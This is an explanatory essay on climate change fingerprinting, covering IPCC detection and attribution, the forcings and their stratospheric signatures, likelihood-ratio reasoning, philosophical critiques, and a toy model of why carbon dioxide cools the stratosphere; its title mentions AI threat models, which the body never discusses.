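# Climate change fingerprinting: how distinctive patterns are used to test causes, and whether AI threat models offer any

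## What detection and attribution try to establish

Climate change fingerprinting is a way to identify what caused a change in the climate. Each possible cause of warming should produce its own pattern of change across the globe, with altitude and over time. Researchers check which pattern, or mixture of patterns, appears in the observations. Climatologists call the wider field "detection and attribution". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that periodically assesses climate research, has drawn on it since the 1990s for its statements about human influence.

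In the *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's 2021 assessment, Allan, Arias and colleagues estimate that the average surface temperature in 2011–2020 was 1.09°C higher than in 1850–1900, with a range of 0.95 to 1.20°C. The land had warmed by 1.59°C and the ocean by 0.88°C. These thermometer measurements alone don't identify a cause. Carbon dioxide rose over the period, but the sun probably also brightened a little, volcanic activity varied from decade to decade, and the climate fluctuates even without outside influences.

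A medical researcher can test a cause using a control group. Climate scientists have only one Earth, which several factors have affected at once, and no unaffected copy for comparison. In *Detection of Climate Change and Attribution of Causes*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, Mitchell, Karoly and colleagues explained that unequivocally identifying the causes of climate change would require experiments that systematically varied each suspected cause and observed the climate's response. Because nobody can run those experiments, the field relies on statistics, physics and climate simulations.

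### The candidate causes

An external forcing is a change imposed on the climate from outside the interacting system of air, ocean and ice, such as a volcanic eruption or power station emissions. Scientists measure a forcing in watts per square metre, by how much it changes the balance between the energy the Earth takes in and the energy it gives off. A positive forcing tends to warm the surface and a negative one tends to cool it.

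Greenhouse gases are the largest factor. They absorb infrared radiation on its way to space. Allan and colleagues report that by 2019 carbon dioxide was 47% above its 1750 level and methane was 156% above. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that it spreads almost evenly around the planet. Mitchell and colleagues put the forcing from all such well-mixed gases at about 2.3 watts per square metre since pre-industrial times.

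Aerosols, tiny airborne particles, mostly cool the climate. Burning coal and oil produces sulphate particles that reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 1995 put the direct effect of human-made aerosols at about −0.5 watts per square metre, with possibly as much again through clouds. These particles don't last long in the air, so their effect is concentrated near and downwind of the places that emit them, where it can more than cancel the greenhouse forcing.

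Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroyed ozone high in the atmosphere, which caused a small negative forcing, while pollution added ozone lower down, which caused a positive forcing. In the attribution literature, "ozone loss" refers to the high-altitude change.

The sun and volcanoes are the main natural forcings. Satellites have tracked the sun's output through its 11-year cycle since the late 1970s, but estimates for earlier times are indirect, and Mitchell and colleagues had low confidence in them. In the reconstructions they reviewed, the sun's direct effect over the 20th century was 20 to 25% of that of greenhouse gases, and the rise came in the early decades. Big eruptions put sulphur into the high atmosphere, forming a haze that reflects sunlight. The forcing from recent eruptions such as Pinatubo's in 1991 peaked at about −3 watts per square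 metre, larger in absolute size than the forcing from all the greenhouse gases, but the surface cooling lasts only two or three years.

The remaining candidate is internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate produces without any change in forcing. El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, is the best-known example, but others are much slower. The ocean stores heat, and random warm and cold weather never cancels exactly, so the remainder builds up into swings that can last for decades or centuries. A warm decade is therefore weak evidence of a change in forcing, and even a fifty-year drift needs to be checked against internal variability.

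In fingerprint studies, "noise" now means internal variability. In 1995 the IPCC also counted the effects of the sun and volcanoes as noise. Under the 2001 definition of detection, a change is compared with internal variability alone, and the sun and volcanoes are among the causes to be tested.

### The layers of the atmosphere

These causes act at different heights as well as in different places. The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where weather occurs. It extends about 8 or 9 km up near the poles and about twice that in the tropics. It generally gets colder with height, and rising and sinking air links temperatures at the surface to those higher up.

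That cooling stops at a boundary called the tropopause. The stratosphere extends from there up to about 50 km, and its air gets warmer with height because ozone absorbs ultraviolet sunlight. The air mixes little vertically, so temperatures depend much more on how much radiation the air at each level absorbs and emits. Researchers often treat the lower stratosphere, up to roughly 25 km, separately from the upper stratosphere, from roughly 35 km to the top. The lower part holds much of the ozone and most of the haze from volcanic eruptions.

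Separating the troposphere from the stratosphere matters because a forcing can warm one and cool the other. Volcanic haze cools the troposphere and warms the stratosphere. Greenhouse gases warm the troposphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm the troposphere without strongly cooling the stratosphere.

### Detection names no cause

Mitchell and colleagues define detection as demonstrating that an observed change differs by a statistically significant amount from what internal variability can explain. For example, a fifty-year temperature rise would count as detected if an undisturbed climate would produce one that large only once in several hundred tries. Detection rules out the explanation that the climate drifted there by itself, but, as the IPCC put it in 1995, it "does not provide a reason for the change". The cause could be more greenhouse gas, a brighter sun,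 or a long lull in volcanic eruptions after a violent period.

A failure to detect a change doesn't show that nothing has happened, because a real effect can be too small to distinguish from the noise for decades.

Attribution asks for more. On the 2001 definition, researchers must show, within a margin of error that they set beforehand, that the observed change meets three conditions:

- it is unlikely to be entirely internal variability;
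- it agrees with the response they would expect from a stated combination of human and natural forcings;
- it does not agree with physically plausible alternatives that leave out important parts of that combination.

The first condition is detection again. The second is easier to meet than it looks, because different causes can raise the global average temperature by the same amount. The third makes a match evidence about causes, because it requires researchers to test rival explanations and find that they fail.

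Attribution concerns a combination of forcings that acted at the same time, some of them against each other, so "is it people or the sun?" is a poor way to put the question. By 2001, researchers had largely moved on to asking how much each forcing contributed and how reliable that estimate was.

The weak point in the definition is the phrase "physically plausible". Mitchell and colleagues concede that no finite amount of data can separate all conceivable explanations, and that nobody can predict which new ones will come along. An unknown cause that mimics greenhouse gases therefore remains logically possible. Researchers can test the alternatives that physics gives them some reason to take seriously, and each one that fails makes it less likely that a good rival remains. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the same is true of any attempt to establish cause and effect from a limited sample.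 That seems right, though it means an attribution is only as reliable as the list of alternatives it was tested against.

### What the simulated planets supply

Researchers can't experiment on copies of the Earth, so they use climate models, programs that calculate how the climate behaves from physical laws. The simplest, energy balance models, calculate surface temperature from incoming and outgoing energy. They need little computing power and their results contain no noise, but they leave out winds and currents and can generally simulate only surface temperature. Most attribution studies use general circulation models, which divide the atmosphere, and usually the ocean, into a three-dimensional grid and calculate step by step how air, water and heat move. These models generate their own weather, and the good ones also generate their own El Niños.

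Studies need such models because the observed record combines the effects of greenhouse gases, aerosols, the sun and volcanoes with internal variability, so the pattern from each cause can't be observed separately. In a model, researchers can isolate each pattern by switching causes on and off.

A control run is a long simulation, often of many centuries, in which every forcing is held constant, so any change in the simulated temperature is internal variability. This variability is hard to estimate from observations. Attribution studies look at changes over 30 to 50 years, and thermometer records that begin in the mid-19th century contain only a few separate periods of that length, all of them affected by changing forcings. A 1,000-year control run contains twenty separate 50-year periods. Tree rings and similar natural archives reach back a thousand years, but their coverage is patchy, and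 volcanoes and the sun also affected temperatures during that time.

A control run shows how much the model's climate varies, but the real climate may vary more. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about this. They write that researchers usually run the test with several models and keep the most cautious answer, or increase the simulated variability and check whether the conclusion still holds.

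A forced run is a model simulation that includes one or more causes, and it shows the pattern those causes should leave. A single forced run is not enough, because it also contains the model's own internal variability, including El Niños that need not fall in the same years as the real ones. Modellers therefore repeat the run several times with the same forcing and slightly different starting conditions. Averaging this set of runs, called an ensemble, partly cancels the random swings while keeping the response to the forcing. An average of four runs has roughly half the noise of a single run.

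Mitchell and colleagues present a set of experiments with the usual design. The modellers simulated the period since the mid-19th century with three ensembles of four runs each. One ensemble had only solar and volcanic forcing, another had only human forcings, and the third had both. The natural-only ensemble is the closest thing there is to a record of the planet without human influence.

Hasselmann (1993) divided the problem along the same lines. Researchers have to identify the signal, work out the statistical properties of the natural background, and develop the best method for detecting the signal against that background. They use forced runs for the first task, control runs for the second, and statistics for the third.

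The models may still be wrong. Two models can respond to the same forcing with quite different patterns, largely because they handle clouds differently, so a study that takes its patterns from one model may get a different result than it would with another.

### From a 1979 proposal to "unequivocal"

The statistical side began with Klaus Hasselmann, a German physicist who first became known for his work on ocean waves. He became the founding director of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg in 1975. His first large contribution to climate science was a model of how short random fluctuations excite slow internal variations, which gave climatologists a theory of the noise. *From Decoding Turbulence to Unveiling the Fingerprint of Climate Change* (von Storch, 2022) dates this contribution to 1976.

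In the 1970s, researchers testing whether an alteration had changed a model's climate usually ran a separate significance test at each grid point. With enough points, some tests pass by chance, and the separate results don't establish whether the change across the whole map is significant. In a 1979 paper, *On the signal-to-noise problem in atmospheric response studies*, Hasselmann proposed testing the whole map at once for a pattern chosen in advance. The paper concerned model experiments, but the same reasoning applies to observations of the real atmosphere.

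The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, found that the surface had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century and that this broadly agreed with the models, but it did not attribute the warming to greenhouse gases. Models were crude, scientists did not know the size of natural variability well, and long reliable records were scarce. The assessment said unequivocal detection was not likely "for a decade or more", as quoted by EBSCO, a publisher of reference databases.

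The IPCC's second assessment came in 1995, though its printed summary, *Climate change 1995*, is dated 1996. By then modellers had begun to include sulphate aerosols, control runs covered several centuries, and researchers had started to compare whole patterns instead of global averages. Government delegates argued at length over which adjective should describe the human influence, until the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, suggested "discernible". The IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". People often quote that line without the caveat in the sentence before it, that the expected signal was "still emerging from the noise of natural variability". The statement gave no figure for the size of the influence.

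Mitchell and colleagues went further in the 2001 assessment, judging that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was "likely" (a better than two-in-three chance) to have come from the increase in greenhouse gases. The IPCC raised this to "very likely" (above 90%) in 2007. In 2013 it concluded that human influence was "extremely likely" (above 95%) to have been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century.

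In 2021, Allan and colleagues dropped the probability and called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. "Unequivocal" applies to the existence of human-caused warming, but the amount is still uncertain. The best estimate is 1.07°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. Greenhouse gases contributed 1.0 to 2.0°C of warming, and other human influences, mainly aerosols, offset between 0 and 0.8°C of it. Solar and volcanic changes moved the temperature by at most 0.1°C in either direction, and internal variability by at most 0.2°C. The range for total human-caused warming is narrower than the range for greenhouse gases alone because strong greenhouse warming with strong aerosol cooling gives much the same total as weaker warming with weaker cooling.

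The main cause of temperature change also differs by altitude. The same summary identifies greenhouse gases as very likely the main driver of tropospheric warming since 1979, and attributes the cooling of the lower stratosphere between 1979 and the mid-1990s mainly to ozone loss.

In 2021 Hasselmann and Syukuro Manabe, a pioneer of climate modelling, shared one half of the Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2021) credits Hasselmann with methods for identifying the fingerprints that natural events and human activities leave in the climate, and says scientists have used these methods "to prove" that human emissions of carbon dioxide have warmed the atmosphere. "Prove" is stronger than the 2001 definition of attribution allows, because under that definition evidence can make a rival explanation very improbable but cannot rule it out completely.

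## What makes a pattern evidence for one cause over another

Attribution requires the rival explanations to fail. Written out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. If cause A were at work, pattern P would probably appear.
2. If a rival cause were at work instead, P would probably not appear.
3. P appears in the observations.
4. So A is more credible, relative to its rivals, than it was before.

A pattern is evidence for one cause over another only if it is less likely under the other cause. The surface has warmed, but that alone gives no reason to prefer greenhouse gases to a brighter sun, because either would warm it. Such evidence is also only comparative. A cause can become more probable relative to every rival considered and still be improbable, either because it was very improbable at the start or because somebody left out a good rival.

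### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure how strongly an observation favours A over a rival B with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if A is true divided by its probability if B is true:

likelihood ratio = Pr(P | A) ÷ Pr(P | B)

An observation favours A if the ratio is above 1, B if it is below 1, and neither if it is exactly 1. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

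The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that either greenhouse gases or a brighter sun caused the recent warming, and that the troposphere has a 0.9 probability of warming in both cases. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so finding a warmer troposphere favours neither cause. Now suppose that the upper stratosphere has a 0.95 probability of cooling under greenhouse forcing and 0.05 under solar forcing. The ratio is 19. After observing this cooling, someone who began with even odds should favour greenhouse gases by 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. Someone who began by thinking the sun ten times as likely should favour greenhouse gases by 19 to 10, or about 66%.

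The ratio is far more sensitive to small changes in the 0.05 probability that a brighter sun would cool the upper stratosphere than to small changes in the 0.95 probability that greenhouse gases would. If greenhouse gases were certain to cool it, the ratio would rise only from 19 to 20. If the probability for a brighter sun were 0.01, the ratio would be 95, and if it were 0.5, the ratio would fall to 1.9. Researchers therefore learn more by studying whether a brighter sun could cool the upper stratosphere than by becoming more certain that greenhouse gases would.

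Scientists can still use tropospheric warming to detect a change, even when it doesn't help them choose between two forcings. If internal variability had only a 0.1 probability of producing that much warming, the warming would be nine times as probable under greenhouse forcing as under internal variability.

Ratios from several observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent once the cause is given. Temperatures at 40 km and 42 km are not, because air at the two heights tends to cool together. Multiplying 19 by 19 would count nearly the same evidence twice.

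It is less clear where the probabilities should come from. Climate models can supply some of them, based on the fraction of simulations in which a pattern appears, but the models may have errors in common. Shepherd (2021), in *Bringing physical reasoning into statistical practice in climate-change science*, points out that statistics built on repeated sampling don't always make sense when there is only one Earth. Some of the probabilities have to be judgements about physics. Most attribution studies don't report likelihood ratios, although Mitchell and colleagues noted that researchers could recast existing studies in Bayesian form without changing their conclusions.

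### Which observations separate which causes

The table shows the expected direction of the response to each forcing. Most entries follow Mitchell and colleagues. The day and night entries for the sun, aerosols and volcanoes are based on the fact that sunlight arrives only by day.

| Observable | Greenhouse gases | Brighter sun | Ozone loss | Sulphate aerosols | Volcanic haze | Pairs it helps to separate |
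|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Warms | Warms | Cools slightly | Cools | Cools for 2–3 years | Greenhouse or sun from the other three |
| Troposphere | Warms | Warms | Little change | Cools | Cools for 2–3 years | Greenhouse or sun from aerosols or volcanoes |
| Lower stratosphere | Cools | Little change | Cools strongly | Little change | Warms for 2–3 years | Greenhouse from sun; aerosols from volcanoes |
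| Upper stratosphere | Cools strongly | Warms or changes little | Cools | Little change | Little lasting change | Greenhouse from sun |
| Day and night | Nights warm slightly more | Days warm at least as much | Little difference | Days cool more | Days cool more | Greenhouse from sun, weakly |
| Land and ocean | Land warms more | Land warms more | Little difference | Land cools more | Land cools more | None beyond what the surface row separates |
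| Hemispheres | North warms more | North warms more | Strongest near Antarctica | North cools more | Depends on the eruption | Ozone loss from aerosols |

Greenhouse gases and a brighter sun have similar effects in most rows of the table. Their effects differ sharply only in the stratosphere, because they heat the air there differently. Mitchell and colleagues called the entry for the sun tentative in 2001 because the simulations generally left out the sun's effect on ozone and how its brightening varies with wavelength.

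The difference between day and night warming is weaker evidence for greenhouse gases over a brighter sun than it first appears. Nights over land have warmed faster than days, but the gap is larger than most models produce from greenhouse gases and sulphates. An increase in cloud, which the models simulate poorly, has also accompanied the change. If the observed change is improbable under greenhouse warming, it strongly favours greenhouse gases only if it is far less probable under a brighter sun.

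Greenhouse gases and ozone loss both cool the lower stratosphere. Cooling there is evidence against the sun as the cause, but it doesn't distinguish between those two. Researchers can tell them apart by also looking at other heights and latitudes. Ozone loss would not warm the troposphere, and its cooling is especially strong at high latitudes. In simulations, two decades of ozone loss cooled the surface by only 0.1 to 0.2°C.

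Internal variability has no column because it has no single pattern. Researchers take its range of patterns from control runs.

Causes that act in different places can leave similar temperature patterns. Sulphates reflect sunlight mainly over the industrial north, yet in one experiment that Mitchell and colleagues describe, the strongest cooling was in the Arctic winter, where the sulphate forcing was small. Sea ice amplifies temperature changes there, whatever their cause. The resulting pattern looked much like that of greenhouse warming with the sign reversed. Climatologists call this resemblance degeneracy.

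How hard it is to tell causes apart by their patterns depends on the model. Mitchell and colleagues report that when different models simulated the response to rising carbon dioxide, the correlation between their surface maps was typically 0.65, where 1 would mean identical patterns. When one model simulated greenhouse gases with and without aerosols, the correlation was typically 0.85, so adding a second cause changed the map less than switching models did.

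Timing can help distinguish two causes that produce the same spatial pattern. After its early rise, the sun showed little lasting change in the second half of the 20th century in any of the reconstructions that Mitchell and colleagues reviewed, whereas greenhouse forcing grew much faster in the later decades.

### Fit, prediction, distinctiveness and uniqueness

When people say a theory "predicted" an observation, they can mean several things, some of which are much better evidence than others.

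A hypothesis fits the data if it agrees with them, perhaps after adjustment. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, gives a case in which researchers read too much into a fit. Global warming slowed between about 1998 and 2013. In a well-known 2013 simulation study, Kosaka and Xie made the surface temperature in a small part of a model's Pacific follow the observations, and the model's global temperature then tracked the slowdown closely. They concluded that Pacific variability had caused the slowdown. Other researchers objected that this was premature because changes in external forcing were also a plausible explanation. Later work gave moderate confidence that both Pacific variability and external forcing had played a substantial part.

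Parker warns of a related danger, that scientists with many uncertain causes to draw on could have explained the opposite outcome just as well. Under any one hypothesis, the probabilities of a slowdown and of no slowdown add up to 1, so a hypothesis that accommodates either equally well gives each a probability of 0.5. Whichever happens, the likelihood ratio favors that hypothesis only over rivals that gave the outcome a probability below 0.5, and it favors any rival that gave the outcome a probability above 0.5.

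A successful prediction is made without the data that later test it, so it can't have been adjusted to fit them, but it can still be poor evidence about causes. The 1995 assessment expected warming to continue, and three of the next five years were the warmest in the thermometer record. But once the climate is warm, any cause that persists will probably keep producing warm years, including a sun that has brightened and stayed bright. Those years were therefore about as probable under a brighter sun as under greenhouse gases, which means the likelihood ratio between the two causes was close to 1.

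A prediction is distinctive if it is probable under one hypothesis and improbable under the listed rivals. Tropospheric warming together with stratospheric cooling is distinctive of greenhouse gases when the rival is a brighter sun alone. The pattern is less distinctive when the rival is a brighter sun combined with ozone loss, since the sun could warm the lower layer while ozone loss cooled the upper one. Showing that neither cause explains the pattern alone does not rule out the combination.

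The IPCC (2007) therefore considers the evidence for a cause substantially stronger if no rescaled combination of the responses to other forcings can explain the change. Researchers usually check this by regression with several patterns. Distinguishing greenhouse gases from combined changes in the sun and ozone takes more detail than warming in the lower atmosphere and cooling above it. It depends on which heights and latitudes cooled most and on whether the sun brightened at the right time.

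A prediction is unique if no other cause, known or unknown, could produce the predicted pattern. Dowding describes a related classification used by political scientists who trace causes through single historical cases. It sorts four tests, devised by Stephen Van Evera, by whether passing is necessary, sufficient, both or neither for accepting a causal claim. Tropospheric warming is close to a test that is necessary but not sufficient. If the troposphere had failed to warm over many decades, the greenhouse account would be in serious doubt, but the warming doesn't establish that account. A unique prediction would make passing sufficient, but no climate fingerprint does that because nobody can list every possible cause.

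### A cause that nobody has listed

Suppose an unrecognised process, X, would warm the troposphere and cool the stratosphere exactly as greenhouse gases do, in the same places and at the same times. Every measurable temperature pattern would then be equally likely under either cause, giving a likelihood ratio of 1, so longer temperature records and better statistics couldn't distinguish X from greenhouse gases.

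X can be added to the earlier illustration with a starting probability of 1%, leaving 49.5% each for greenhouse gases and the sun. If upper stratospheric cooling also has a probability of 0.95 under X, then observing it raises greenhouse gases to about 93% and X to nearly 2%, while the sun falls to about 5%. Greenhouse gases and X rise by the same factor, so X remains about one-fiftieth as probable as greenhouse gases. X is still improbable only because it started with a low probability, so the case against it has to come from something other than the fingerprint.

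Some of that case comes from the known physics of greenhouse gases. Their concentrations have risen, and they absorb infrared radiation whether or not X exists. If X caused most of the warming, something must also have kept the gases from having their expected effect. Parker similarly argues that an unrecognised factor could be responsible for most of the warming only if evidence from climate models, statistical analyses and ancient climates were all significantly misleading. X is therefore much less plausible than "unknown cause" sounds, because it can't simply replace greenhouse gases in the explanation.

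Physicists can also test a proposed mechanism directly. The best-known example is cosmic rays, fast particles from outside the solar system. The sun's activity affects how many reach the Earth, and some scientists have suggested that they cause warming by altering cloud formation. Climate models don't normally include this effect, so the fact that they can explain the warming without it doesn't rule it out. Parker reports that laboratory and observational studies appear to have eliminated it as a major cause, and that the IPCC has high confidence that its contribution since 1750 was negligible.

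Fingerprint studies can account for an unrecognised process that amplifies the effect of a known cause, provided that it doesn't change the effect's pattern or timing. If such a process doubled the sun's effect, estimating the size of the solar pattern from observations would give the doubled size. Mitchell and colleagues therefore judged that detection of greenhouse warming was robust to possible amplification of this kind in the solar signal. An unknown cause with a greenhouse-like pattern would be a much greater threat to that detection.

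Checking the steps between a cause and its effect also helps distinguish that cause from others. After an eruption, for instance, haze spreads, the haze changes how much radiation reaches different levels of the atmosphere, and temperatures respond. To be mistaken for an eruption, another cause would have to produce the same intermediate steps as well as the same final temperatures. Wentland (2024) developed a statistical method of attribution through a chain of responses and tested it on simulations of the 1991 Pinatubo eruption. It detected and attributed responses far better than similar methods that ignored the chain. Because the modellers knew the right answer in these simulations, the test supports the method more than any particular finding about the real climate.

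Finally, many people have looked for a rival explanation. Parker applies what the philosopher Richard Dawid and his co-authors call the no-alternatives argument, which holds that if a long and genuine search for a viable alternative fails, the failure gives the surviving explanation some support. Climate contrarians have had a strong motive to search, and they have proposed many candidates. How much support this gives depends on whether the searchers would probably have found a good rival if one existed. That seems likely for large influences on the Earth's heat balance but not for small ones, and Parker accepts that some small contributors may still be unidentified.

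### Parker and Katzav on what the studies establish

Philosophers of science have asked whether fingerprint studies meet the standards they would apply elsewhere. *Comparative Process Tracing and Climate Change Fingerprints* (Parker, 2010) opened one line of discussion by comparing the studies with a method that the philosopher Daniel Steel had described for extending causal conclusions from one system to another. If a chemical causes cancer in rats, for example, toxicologists can test whether it does so in people by working out the steps by which it acts in rats and comparing them with the same steps in people. In the streamlined version of the method, they mainly check the later steps, where any important earlier difference should show up.

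In a fingerprint study, the simulated climate takes the place of the rat, and the fingerprints are the later steps that researchers compare. The difference, as Parker noted, is that the mechanism is simulated. A climate model contains only the processes its makers put in, whereas a rat's liver works whether or not anyone understands it. Errors in the model could cancel out and produce the right pattern for the wrong reasons. Parker argued that it therefore matters whether results stay the same under different models and assumptions, which philosophers call robustness, and whether different kinds of evidence agree.

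In 2013 Joel Katzav, also a philosopher, made a more specific complaint about the evidence that human activity caused more than half of the warming since 1950. He used Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing, in which data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. He argued that researchers had not convincingly ruled out a more modest claim, that greenhouse gases caused somewhat less than half of the warming and internal variability caused more than usually supposed. The studies tended to rely on best-guess simulations of internal variability, without thoroughly investigating how large it might plausibly be. He conceded that there might be good evidence that human activity caused some of the warming.

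Katzav chose a rival hypothesis that is hard to distinguish by its pattern. A brighter sun and greenhouse gases would produce changes of opposite sign in the upper stratosphere, but the pattern would be nearly the same whether greenhouse gases caused 45% or 55% of the warming. An observation that gives a ratio of 19 against the sun may therefore give a ratio close to 1 between those two percentages. The dispute is over how much of the warming greenhouse gases caused, so the size of internal variability matters a great deal.

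In her 2024 book Parker replies that the claim now has at least strong warrant. She uses a scale devised by the philosopher Julian Reiss that runs from weak warrant to proof, according to how many relevant alternatives the evidence eliminates. Her best argument is that "more than half" is already a cautious claim, because the best estimate of greenhouse warming is larger than all of the observed warming, aerosols having offset part of it. She still allows for reasonable disagreement, because how much evidence is enough to reject an alternative depends partly on how bad it would be to reject it wrongly, and people can differ about that.

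In 2010, Parker found little agreement among attribution studies beyond broad qualitative similarities. In *Stability in Climate Change Attribution*, a preprint for a 2024 conference, Dethier points to closer agreement among three recent studies that the IPCC compared in 2021. They estimated human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019 at 1.11, 1.06 and 1.03°C, even though they handled internal variability in very different ways. Observed warming over the same period was 1.06°C.

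Dethier treats this agreement like any other evidence, which supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. By that rule, the agreement does not confirm the estimates of internal variability, because other work suggests that the studies would have agreed even if those estimates had been quite wrong. Dethier thinks this insensitivity is good for the attribution results, since a realistic error in the estimates would not change the results much.

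The main support for this is a stress test published in 2021 by Sippel and colleagues. They estimated the minimum share of the warming from 1980 to 2019 that external forcing must have caused if internal variability were much larger than expected. With variability doubled, the best estimates of that minimum ranged from roughly 55% to 80%, depending on the regression technique. When they instead assumed that the real climate behaved like the most variable 5% of simulations, the range was roughly 45% to 75%. The low end of that range is just under half, so it does not guarantee that forcing caused most of the warming, but it leaves no doubt that forcing caused a large part. Katzav's distinction between "most" and "some" therefore still matters, but only under assumptions that Dethier regards as unrealistic.

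## Why carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere and a brighter sun does not

Greenhouse gases warm the planet's surface but cool the upper stratosphere, while a brighter sun warms both. The fingerprint case against the sun depends on this difference. The stratosphere gets much of its heat directly from sunlight and loses heat by emitting infrared radiation. Extra carbon dioxide speeds up the heat loss without changing the supply of sunlight, whereas a brighter sun increases that supply.

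### How a layer of stratospheric air keeps its temperature

Ozone heats a layer of air in the stratosphere by absorbing ultraviolet sunlight. Carbon dioxide heats the layer by absorbing infrared radiation from the surface and the air below, but also cools it by emitting infrared, half upwards and half downwards. The warmer the layer, the more infrared it emits.

Winds move heat within the stratosphere, but these transfers cancel in the global average, as Cohen, Pincus and Polvani (2026) point out in *Stratospheric cooling and amplification of radiative forcing with rising carbon dioxide*. The average temperature at each height therefore settles where the air emits as much radiation as it absorbs.

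A gas that absorbs well at some wavelength emits equally well at that wavelength. Adding carbon dioxide to the stratosphere therefore increases the infrared it absorbs from below and the infrared it emits by the same proportion. Emission was already the larger of the two, because it also removed the heat ozone gains by absorbing sunlight, so it rises by more. The heat from ozone stays about the same, because carbon dioxide absorbs very little sunlight. The stratosphere now loses more heat than it gains, and it cools until the two match again.

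The troposphere responds differently because rising and sinking air ties its temperature to that of the surface. With more carbon dioxide, the infrared that escapes to space comes on average from higher in the troposphere, where the air is colder and emits less. The planet then absorbs more energy than it emits, so the surface and troposphere warm together until the balance returns.

### The balance in numbers

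A toy model of one thin layer shows the effect. Let F be the infrared flux arriving from below, Q the sunlight that the layer absorbs, and T its temperature in kelvins (K). The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of the infrared passing through the layer that it absorbs. It also measures how well the layer emits. Physics gives the emission from each face as εσT⁴, where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. The layer has two faces, so the balance is

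2εσT⁴ = εF + Q

and dividing by 2ε gives

σT⁴ = F/2 + Q/(2ε).

Only the last term contains ε. If the layer absorbs any sunlight at all, raising ε shrinks that term and lowers the temperature.

If F = 240 and Q = 12 watts per square metre, with ε = 0.10, the layer absorbs 24 watts from below and 12 from the sun. To balance this it must emit 36, which requires a temperature of about 237.4 K. Adding carbon dioxide can be represented by raising ε to 0.12. At the old temperature, the layer would then absorb 40.8 watts but emit 43.2, so it cools until it emits 40.8, at about 234.0 K.

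| Case | ε | F | Q | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 240 | 12 | 237.4 K |
| More carbon dioxide | 0.12 | 240 | 12 | 234.0 K |
| Sun 1% brighter | 0.10 | 242.4 | 12.12 | 238.0 K |
| No ozone heating | 0.10 or 0.12 | 240 | 0 | 214.5 K |

If the sun brightens by 1%, F and Q both rise by 1% once the surface has adjusted, and the layer warms by about 0.6 K. That brightening would add roughly 2.4 watts per square metre to the sunlight the Earth absorbs, close to the 2.3 that Mitchell and colleagues gave for the well-mixed greenhouse gases. The toy model therefore compares carbon dioxide with a sun that could have warmed the surface by a similar amount, although the real sun changed by much less.

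In the last row, which has no ozone heating, the layer's temperature doesn't depend on ε, so adding carbon dioxide wouldn't change it.

The values of ε are round numbers chosen for convenience, so 3.4 K is not an estimate of real cooling. Three simplifications in the toy model also affect the answer. The layer absorbs the same fraction of infrared at every wavelength, but carbon dioxide acts mainly in a band around 15 micrometres. F is held constant, although more carbon dioxide lower down changes how much infrared arrives within that band. The model also has only one layer, so it can't show why the real cooling grows with height.

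### Does heat trapped below starve the stratosphere?

A popular explanation of the cooling, which leaves out ozone, is that carbon dioxide traps heat near the surface, so less heat reaches the stratosphere, much as an attic gets colder when somebody insulates its floor.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the surface eventually warms until the Earth again sends as much energy to space as it absorbs from the sun. All of that energy passes through the stratosphere, so once the balance returns, a shortage in the total energy from below can't keep the stratosphere cold.

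*Why CO2 cools the middle atmosphere* (Goessling and Bathiany, 2016) uses a "grey" model, in which the atmosphere absorbs infrared equally at all wavelengths and absorbs no sunlight. Adding absorber to the model cooled the upper air at first, because less infrared reached it. This cooling disappeared as the surface warmed. At the new balance, every level was warmer than before except the very top, which returned to its old temperature.

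On the real Earth, this has some importance even as a temporary effect. The stratosphere adjusts much faster than the surface and the oceans, so for a while after carbon dioxide rises, the stratosphere receives less infrared than it eventually will.

There is also a permanent version, which depends on the atmosphere not being grey. The "window" is a range of wavelengths, from about 8 to 12 micrometres, at which much of the surface's infrared escapes directly to space. Goessling and Bathiany added a perfectly clear window to their model. When the surface warms, more energy leaves through the window. The total must still match the absorbed sunlight, so less leaves at the other wavelengths, which are the ones the stratosphere absorbs.

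Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of the 240 watts leave through the window and 160 leave at the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs. If surface warming raises the window's share to 84, the rest must fall to 156. The planet is back in balance, but the stratosphere permanently receives less of the infrared it can absorb. Goessling and Bathiany call this the blocking effect. In the thin-layer toy model, a 5% fall in F on top of the higher ε would lower the temperature from 234.0 K to about 231.9 K.

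They then simulated a sudden increase in carbon dioxide with a full general circulation model. Blocking and the ozone mechanism, which they call the indirect solar effect, each accounted for roughly half of the permanent cooling of the stratosphere and the mesosphere, the layer above it. The ozone mechanism contributed more around the top of the stratosphere, and blocking more elsewhere. The ozone mechanism does not explain well why the cooling continues high into the mesosphere, where solar heating gets weaker, but blocking helps explain it.

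The popular explanation is right only about the infrared at certain wavelengths, and is wrong about the total heat reaching the stratosphere once the surface has finished warming in response to the added carbon dioxide.

Other gases can be used to check this reasoning. Chlorofluorocarbons absorb in the window, so in the stratosphere they absorb radiation directly from the warm surface and lower troposphere but emit at the stratosphere's own low temperature. Goessling and Bathiany note that some of these gases tend to warm the lower stratosphere, leaving aside the effect of the ozone they destroy. Methane and nitrous oxide affect stratospheric temperatures much less than carbon dioxide does. The statement that greenhouse gases cool the stratosphere is therefore mostly about carbon dioxide.

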